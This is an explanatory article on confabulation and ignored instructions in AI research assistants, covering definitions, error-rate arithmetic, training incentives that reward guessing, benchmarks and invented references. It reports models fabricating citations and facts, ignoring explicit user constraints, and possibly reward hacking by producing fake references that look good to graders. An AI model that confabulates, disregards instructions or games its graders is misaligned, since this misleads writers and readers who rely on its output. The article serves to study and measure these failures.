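# Confabulation and ignored instructions in AI research assistants

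## What confabulation means and how its frequency is counted

AI research assistants are language models that people use to find, read, summarise, draft or edit material for a piece of writing, with or without web search. They sometimes confabulate, meaning they produce fluent, plausible statements without adequate grounds, and the statements prove false or have no source. Most people call this "hallucination", a more common and broader word for false or unsupported output from a model. The assistants also disregard instructions. For example, they may write twice as much as the user's word limit allows, or change quotations they were asked to leave alone. Both failures are serious in nonfiction, where readers take facts, references and quotations largely on trust.

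Suppose a writer asks an assistant for a short paragraph on Florence Nightingale in the Crimean War. The draft correctly says that she reached the military hospital at Scutari in November 1854. It then supports a claim about death rates by citing an invented article in a real medical history journal, complete with author, volume and page numbers. It ends with a line in quotation marks: "The first requirement of a hospital is to do the sick no harm." Nightingale wrote something similar in *Notes on Hospitals*, but her sentence opens "It may seem a strange principle to enunciate", and the rest of her wording differs too. All three sentences read equally well, and a reader who knows the date is right may trust the other two more because of it.

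### How an assistant produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. In training, it processes a very large amount of text and learns to rank tokens by how likely they are to follow a given sequence. Developers then fine-tune it on human feedback to make its answers more useful and accurate. According to Pantsar and Fabry's *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (2024), a chatbot responds to a request by working out which tokens are most likely to go with the input and outputting them as ordinary sentences. Some randomness in choosing among the top candidates makes the prose more varied, so the same question can get different answers. Earlier questions and replies in the conversation also affect each new reply.

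The model produces the date of Nightingale's arrival and the reference to an article that nobody wrote by that same procedure. The US standards institute NIST notes in its profile of generative AI risks, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), that predicting the next word can produce accurate text but also text that is inaccurate or contradicts itself. References have a very regular form, so a model can fill in a likely surname, journal and year whether or not the combination exists.

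A closed-book answer is one that a model gives using only what it learned in training. In retrieval, software fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers, and a user who uploads a folder of papers does much the same by hand. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that retrieval doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed). But the model can now compose its answer from the supplied sources, and it can decline more safely when they hold no evidence. It still writes token by token, and its training still influences which tokens it chooses. The psychiatric researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that language models lack robust source tracking, meaning that the text carries no record of where its contents came from. Tools that cite their sources partly make up for this.

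Editing can also introduce errors into quotations that the author copied correctly. An assistant revising a draft often writes the whole passage out again, predicting the words of a quotation as it predicts the rest of the text, so the quotation can end up smoother but wrong.

### From the clinic to the chatbot

Confabulation was a clinical term before anyone applied it to software. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of memory research, traces it to the Russian psychiatrist Korsakoff's late nineteenth-century accounts of amnesic patients. In 1901 Bonhoeffer separated spontaneous confabulation, which came with dream-like ideas, from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covered a gap in memory. The neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman later gave the distinction its usual modern form, in which patients produce provoked confabulations in reply to direct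 questions and spontaneous ones without prompting. Neither kind involves an intent to deceive. Patients typically believe what they say, and according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, they feel strongly that they are right and resist correction.

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man, C, who admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. After about ten weeks in a London hospital, C told his doctors that he had been there two days. He gave the year as 1976, about 25 years out. He said that his brother had emigrated, although the brother was visiting every week, and that he had worked the previous year as an aircraft technician, a job he had held thirty years before. Much of this was real information put in the wrong context. AI-written bibliographies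 often show the same pattern, listing a real author and a real journal for an article that belongs to neither.

In a 2023 article for Ars Technica, which Pantsar and Fabry quote at length, the journalist Benj Edwards argued for using the word "confabulation" for chatbots. When a person confabulates, the brain convincingly fills a gap in memory, and a chatbot that lacks some piece of information similarly fills the gap with plausible words. (Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that Edwards later lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI had invented.) Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, also prefer the term, arguing from medicine that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus and a language model has no senses. De Boer's group agree that "confabulation" is the better word for text,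 but they limit the comparison to outward behaviour because a model has no episodic memory to lose.

*The Character of Confabulation* also tries to apply Kopelman's two kinds of confabulation to a language model. It sorts the failures among 200 answers to trivia questions, calling confident, elaborate inventions "spontaneous" and briefer wrong answers "provoked". With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them (29% spontaneous, 37% provoked). With reasoning switched off, it refused 69% of the time. Reasoning raised accuracy from 3% to 17%, but the accuracy figures don't show how much confabulation came with that gain. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The labels also fit loosely, because even the "spontaneous" answers were prompted by questions.

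### Rival definitions

NIST uses the term "confabulation" for what people colloquially call hallucination or fabrication, and defines it as confidently stated but erroneous or false content. The definition also includes output that diverges from the user's prompt or contradicts the model's earlier output in the same context.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulation much more narrowly, as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. In their example, a model is asked several times, in identical words, for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Their definition excludes errors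 that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, "lying" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Because confabulated answers vary, software can look for them by checking whether repeated answers disagree.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite. They ask a model each question in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and five randomness settings. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", because they reason that the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. They call the error a confabulation only if every version fails and the model never expresses doubt. So when a model wavers between G12C and G12D, Farquhar and colleagues say it confabulates, while Kim and colleagues call its G12D answers semantic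 illusions. If a model confidently answered G12D every time, Kim and colleagues would call that a confabulation and Farquhar and colleagues would not. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

The confusion extends well beyond those two groups. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had.

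Some critics would drop the psychiatric vocabulary altogether. Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" fails as a metaphor because chatbots perceive nothing, and that "confabulation" is little better. Clinicians disagree about what confabulation covers. In the narrow sense of false memory, it requires someone who seems to remember an episode from their own life, and a chatbot has no such episodes. Human confabulation also appears to help people make sense of themselves, and there is no evidence that chatbots do anything similar. *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* (Hatem, Simmons and Thornton, 2023) adds that talk of AI hallucinations can stigmatise people who hallucinate, and proposes "AI misinformation" instead. Others prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech that is indifferent to truth. The Scientific American essay *AI's Bullshitting Obscures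 Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* holds that, in this sense, a chatbot is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

That describes the mechanism fairly, because the same process produces true and false sentences, but an editor still needs a word for the false ones.

Most of these objections concern what goes on inside a model, so the definition at the start of this section avoids them by describing only the output. A confabulation is a fluent, plausible statement that a model produces without adequate grounds and that is false or has no source. This definition excludes some related failures. A model that repeats a popular misconception has some grounds, because many web pages contain it, and de Boer and colleagues call such a model misinformed. Lying requires an intent to deceive, which nobody can detect from a sentence alone. In a misreading, the model had a real source available but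 reported it wrongly. These distinctions matter for repair, because a search may supply a missing fact, but a misreading can be found only by comparing the sentence with the page.

### Where ignored instructions overlap

An ignored instruction is a user request that the assistant could have followed but did not. The clearest cases involve a constraint, which is a single checkable instruction about the answer, such as a word limit or a ban on outside sources.

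Confabulation and ignored instructions can occur in the same document. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for an editorial with references. The first draft had none. When asked for up to six, ChatGPT supplied a list but cited nothing in the text. When asked to add the citations, it supplied the list again. After another request, it added citations but gave an incomplete list. When the list was finally complete, one of its references was fictitious. Assistants have improved a great deal since 2023, but the example shows that a user can make several requests to fix how references are presented before discovering that a cited work does not exist.

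Confabulation and ignored instructions overlap most when a user limits the sources. Suppose the writer on Nightingale uploads six papers and tells the assistant to use nothing else, but the number of nurses who went with her isn't in any of them. The assistant writes "38", from its training. The usual figure is 38, so the statement is true, but the assistant has ignored the instruction. If it had written "52", it would have both ignored the instruction and confabulated. If it credits the figure of 38 to one of the six papers, the citation is false even though the number is right.

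Researchers often count confabulation and ignored instructions together. NIST's definition of confabulation includes divergence from the prompt, and *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes "faithfulness hallucinations" that violate either the instructions or the source. *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, a small student project by Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, lists "explicit constraint violation" among eight types of confabulation. They judged 359 of 608 responses (59%) from one small model to be confabulatory. Their prompts aimed to provoke confabulation, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. Agreement between individual annotators was only moderate.

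### What a rate counts

Even with an agreed definition, a confabulation percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and get 50 right. One often abstains, meaning it says "I don't know" or declines to answer, while the other nearly always guesses.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 50 / 10 / 40 | 50 / 45 / 5 |
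| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 45% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 20% | 90% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 17% | 47% |

Published benchmarks use all of these denominators or close relatives of them. *KGHaluBench* (2026) removes abstentions from the total before it calculates one of its rates. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, divides incorrect answers by all answers that were not fully correct:

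hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of abstentions. Correct answers do not enter into it. The rate therefore describes what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, and readers easily mistake it for the chance that any given answer is wrong.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, scored 54% for accuracy on this test, with a hallucination rate of 88%. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Those made up 46 of every 100 questions, so the model gave a wrong answer to about 40 in 100. A newsletter item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, explained the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, which cannot be right because 54% and 88% add up to more than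 100%. The Decoder correctly read the figure as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

Because a long answer can contain many claims, errors can also be counted either per claim or per answer. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives both counts. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The count of responses leaves out minor errors, so the two measures differ in more than their unit. One answer can also contain several errors. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), 1,789 of the 4,000 Arabic answers (44.7%) contained an error. Those answers held 2,419 separate errors, and 396 of them had more than one.

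Errors by the grader can change a hallucination count as much as the choice of unit does. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 flagged instances and found 284 true hallucinations and 235 mistakes by the verifier that had flagged them. The rest came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. The four set-ups in the study often made the same error, so the 284 true hallucinations came down to 59 distinct audit entries, spread over 39 questions. The number of hallucinations could be reported as 284 or 59, depending on whether repeated errors are counted separately, but 606 would be plainly wrong.

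For a writer or publisher the unit that matters most is usually the whole document, and a low rate per reference can become a high rate per document. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's references are bad, and that each reference is bad or good independently of the others. The chance that any one reference is sound is 0.98, and the chance that all 50 in a document are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one bad reference is the remainder:

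1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

So 64% of such documents would contain at least one bad reference. The share would be 18% with 10 references and 98% with 200. To bring it below 5% for 50-reference documents, the assistant would have to get no more than about one reference in a thousand wrong.

Assuming that each reference is bad independently of the others is convenient but often inaccurate. A writer may check most references by hand and paste in one unchecked batch, or an assistant may do well on a famous subject and badly on an obscure one. The same 2% rate per reference could mean that 2% of documents have wholly invented bibliographies and the rest have no bad references, or that every document contains exactly one bad reference.

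## Why a model answers when it does not know

An assistant that answers closed-book, with no source to consult, can only abstain or guess if its training left out the fact the user wants. It may guess even when the user has asked it not to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

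A widely discussed paper by Kalai and colleagues, written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, gives a separate explanation for each of the two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on human feedback, turns the base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that post-training fails to remove them because the tests developers care about reward guessing.

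### Facts with no pattern behind them

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling mostly follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't infer it from other people's birthdays, however many the text contains, and every date looks as plausible as the true one.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by linking the task of writing true statements to the task of recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take this test: it labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They prove that, for a model trained on error-free text,

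error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates. So a base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones.

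The paper estimates how many using a method from Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further mentions would be of birthdays the model has never seen and would have to guess. The paper concludes that a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

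The full result subtracts some corrections from that 20%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that appear once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With one million examples, it falls to about 8%. The birthdays mentioned once only indicate how many similar facts are missing from the training data. The model may still answer questions about those birthdays correctly, because it may have memorised them.

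The assumption of error-free text makes the result stronger, because real training data contains mistakes that a model can copy. It also avoids a problem in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which defined a fact as anything the source documents might contain (*Innovation*, 2026). Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating only when it produced statements that Wikipedia lacks, whether or not they were true.

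The bound explains invented references less well. Authors and publishers publicise their work, so a typical article appears in the training text many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other articles' bibliographies. Few references should therefore appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, that the fault lies in how models store such information, since a neural network is a less reliable record of titles than a database.

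The bound also applies only to well-calibrated models. Base models tend to be well calibrated, but post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact. The 2025 paper gives a trivial example of a system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

### How grading rewards a guess

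Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing, however unsure it is. With a 10% chance of being right, it can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still score an honest "I don't know" lower than a helpful-looking answer with errors.

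The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, shows the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The scores in the last two rows can be calculated from the first three.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty for errors | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, 3 points off for each error | −46.4 | −209.8 |

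A leaderboard that reports only accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The remedy that the paper proposes is to penalise errors, and the size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is some number between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

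p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), and the pt terms cancel to leave p > t. So the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) If a model is 90% likely to be right, its expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 75%, the expected score is zero, the same as for abstaining. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 points sets it at 90%.

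All this assumes that the model can estimate p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and notes that the rule gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unlikely to be right, but doesn't provide an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

### Whether better incentives would work

Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it abstained on only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored lower before because it declined more questions, not because it knew less.

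The *Nature* version also reports tests of four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The tests used a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), so a developer who cared about a leaderboard would have left it out. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for a wrong answer, including zero.

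In the same test, the models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

Results differ in other tests of how much models respond to a stated penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a test in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, although they still fell short of the best strategy. It also cites RiskEval, in which abstention hardly changed, and I-CALM, in which models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models effectively "penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt. It instead builds the penalty into training, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a chosen deduction for a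 wrong one. This produced models that abstain, which makes it a stronger method than adding "don't guess" to a prompt. Different deductions produced more or less cautious models, but training a separate model for each penalty worked better than training one model to adapt to all of them.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, must always produce another token and has no internal means of withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a statement is true. On this view, rewards can change how a model phrases its output, but only an external checker can stop it inventing things. As evidence, they report that their "Licensing Oracle" let no false answers through in their tests. It compares each proposed answer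 with a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the answer doesn't fit.

That result shows that checking against a good database works, but it doesn't show that training can't. A model also says "I don't know" by producing tokens, as Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge when they call abstention just another learned pattern. The disagreement is over whether a model has any internal signal that could trigger that pattern at the right moments. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, assumes it does and argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain.

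Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to determine whether models invent references because they can't recall real ones or because they have learned that invented references look good to a grader. The study put 900 questions to 12 versions of open-weight models, from base models to fully trained assistants. Some questions asked for real but obscure works, and others for works that do not exist. Inability alone should produce similar behavior in both cases, while a learned incentive should produce different behavior. Post-training raised the rate of fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%, and asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but not in the original base models. However, the rise was not concentrated where the incentive theory predicted. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while failing at its purpose)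 is possible but unproven, since a model that has only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Some of the best evidence for an internal signal comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group is active by default when a user asks a question and pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer. Another group becomes active when the model recognises a name and suppresses the first.

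The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers switched on the features for a known name, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

A model may answer wrongly when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The researchers think it recognised his name well enough to suppress the refusal but could not recall anything he had written. If that is right, a writer should be especially careful with people and works of middling fame. The model may refuse to answer about a completely obscure name, and it has probably seen enough text about a very famous one to answer correctly.

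Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). Strengthening a model's internal signal for an unknown name made it refuse questions about well-known people and places, and strengthening the signal for a known name made it invent details about unknown ones. These experiments show that the signals affect the answer, but not how many everyday errors they cause. Anthropic's researchers said their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

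Models also differ in how strongly they default to refusing. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people of varying prominence. Many tended to refuse when the person was little known, as Anthropic's account would predict. Others never refused and wrote a confident-looking biography of everyone. This difference fits the view that models learn to refuse in training.

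Besides a sense of familiarity, a model's confidence can signal whether its answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the error rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell steadily as its confidence rose. Confidence also predicted when the model would abstain, but without instructions about a threshold, it kept answering until its confidence fell below about 39%. By the scoring rule above, answering at 40% confidence loses points on average even if a wrong answer loses only as many points as a right answer earns. These results count against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that models have nothing to base an abstention on. For this model at least, the more obvious problem is that it answers when its confidence is too low.

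Not every closed-book error is due to a missing fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a model might have to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi when told that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The mention of relativity makes the model more likely to answer Einstein, even though the "not" excludes him. Across 2,925 questions and eight model set-ups, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models saw only the candidates' names. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The questions were designed to mislead, so the error rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. But the results show that a model can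 answer wrongly despite having all the information it needs, and a signal for missing knowledge would not catch such an error.

### What current models do with hard questions

*AA-Omniscience* is a benchmark that penalizes wrong guesses. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point and an abstention scored 0, so a model could expect to gain from answering only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. All but three of the models tested at launch were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first because it guessed less.

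The current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers every question once, without search or other tools. The current version dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the live results page, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers must have been wrong. That leaves about 9% that it declined or answered only in part. Its hallucination rate, which leaves correct answers out of the count, is therefore

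12 / (12 + 9) ≈ 57%

The published scores are rounded, so the true hallucination rate of the model with the most correct answers could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. That sounds alarming, but only about one in eight of the model's answers was wrong.

The hallucination rate can rise as a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned enough to answer five of those nine remaining questions correctly and made no new mistakes. It would then have 84% right, 12% wrong and 4% declined or partly right, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%.

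Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 88% on the original version about a year earlier. The questions have changed since then, but not enough to account for such a large drop, so the newer models must abstain far more readily. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model that small can't store many facts, but it can still score well on this measure by declining to answer most of the questions it doesn't know.

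Abstaining that readily also means giving fewer right answers. The three highest net scores all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings, and the third is 64, so neither of the two Gemini models can have scored more than that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a net score of 64 means about 65% right, 1% wrong and 34% declined or partly right, which is the best case for Gemini. A user would get at least 14 fewer right answers per 100 questions than with Fable 5.2 and have many more left to look up, but would get about 1 wrong answer instead of 12.

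The better model for a user depends on how much harm a mistake would do. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12, or 43. A Gemini model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that if it answered about half the questions correctly. Someone looking for leads to follow up may prefer the extra right answers. The cautious model is probably safer for an author who will print the answers unchecked, since nothing marks the wrong ones.

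These percentages describe deliberately difficult questions that the models answered from memory, and everyday questions should produce fewer errors. The benchmark partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint. Artificial Analysis includes it in its main index of model intelligence, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for another 5%, so developers can now improve a model's position on a prominent ranking by teaching it to abstain.

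### Easy questions and consistency

A model that does well on hard questions may still sometimes fail easy ones. Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this problem on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 544 short tasks, which most people could do without special knowledge, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four close variants. A family was included only if at least one of five recent models failed its original task at least once in four attempts.

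The researchers tested 18 models and scored each family in two ways. The lenient score counts a family as passed if the model succeeds at least once, and the strict score only if it succeeds every time. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on the lenient score, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. The weakest model had a gap of 80 percentage points between the two scores.

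Much of that drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others, it will succeed four times in a row only about 89% of the time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92.4%, which means it failed at least once on about one family in thirteen. The same company's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came next.

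The exam tests for invented facts less than its name might suggest. About 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, and few of the tasks depend on recalling obscure information. The best models could solve every family of tasks at least some of the time, so their failures on simple tasks are mostly failures of consistency. An author who gets a right answer from an assistant on one easy question therefore can't assume that it will always answer that question correctly.

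## Invented references and how many reach print

A reference is harder for a model to recall than a single fact because its parts must all belong to the same work: the authors, title, journal or conference, year, and often an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the work online. If a famous paper appeared thousands of times in the training data, the model may reproduce every part correctly. For a little-known paper, it may retain only the subject and a surname, and it fills in the rest with details that are typical of such references.

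### How a model assembles a reference

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a false reference in a published survey of research on language models. The survey credits Schramowski and two co-authors, named as Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen, with a 2022 article in the journal *Patterns* called "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases", but no such article exists. Schramowski did publish an article on a similar subject that year with Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and two others, but it has a different title and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The false reference even has a DOI with the correct prefix for *Patterns*. İlter calls this a "chimeric reference", a reference whose parts are all plausible, and some taken from real publications, but which matches no publication as a whole.

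In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, for references on 50 computer science topics, without search. When the models listed 15 references at a time, none got the authors right in more than 14% of them, while the best model got 40% of the titles right. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect errors from one model's internal activity. A classifier trained on wrong author names detected those well but did little better than chance on wrong titles, and the same was true between other parts of a reference. The model therefore seems to recall each part separately, which would explain how a correct title can appear with the wrong authors.

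Errors were more frequent in longer lists. One model got 55% of titles right when asked for five references and 34% when asked for 15. The models were most accurate on the first two entries in a list. The citation style (APA, Chicago and so on) made no measurable difference.

An editor has to treat an invented work differently from a real work cited with corrupted details. An invented work leaves the claim it was cited for without evidence, whereas a careful reader can often find the real work and correct the entry. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, lists several common corruptions, including a swapped keyword in the title, a fluent paraphrase of the title, and added or missing authors.

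Some references are hard to classify as real or invented. İlter found one to Self-Refine, a real and well-known paper, with the correct identifier, an invented author list and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. A reader who clicks the link will reach the real paper and may assume that the rest of the reference is right. Some studies check only the title, so they accept a real title with invented authors, while others count that as a fabrication.

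### How often models invent references on request

Naser (2026) reports one of the largest tests in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. The study asked ten commercial models without search about roughly 100 topics in four academic fields, then checked their 69,557 citations against three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

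Those figures are too high because of how the study scored matches. It gave each citation up to 100 points for similarity to a database record, mostly for the title. Citations scoring 80 or more counted as confirmed. Those scoring 65 to 79 were "probable" matches, but the study counted them as hallucinated in its headline rates. A check of a sample by another model with web search found that 71 of 75 probable matches were real works, as were 8 of 75 citations with lower scores.

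If probable matches count as real, the range across the ten models shrinks to between 9.3% and 23.8%. The rate for all the citations together falls from 42% to 17%. Correcting for the errors in both samples hardly changes the lower figure. Of the 12,089 citations that scored below 65, about 67 in 75 were probably bad, and of the 16,939 probable matches about 4 in 75 were:

(12,089 × 67/75 + 16,939 × 4/75) / 69,557 ≈ 17%

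This is still a rough estimate, because the samples were small and a model judged them. The overall rates also include answers to prompts that supplied a list of papers to choose from, which should have made invention rarer. Most of the models were small or mid-range, since Naser left out the largest ones and those that specialise in reasoning.

The comparisons between models and subjects are more useful than the overall rate. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classics. Unmatched citations were nearly twice as common in structural engineering as in AI research, probably because training data includes less of the engineering literature. On the looser count, OpenAI's rate fell from 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3% for the newer GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 19.2% for Haiku 3.5 to 22.8% for Haiku 4.5.

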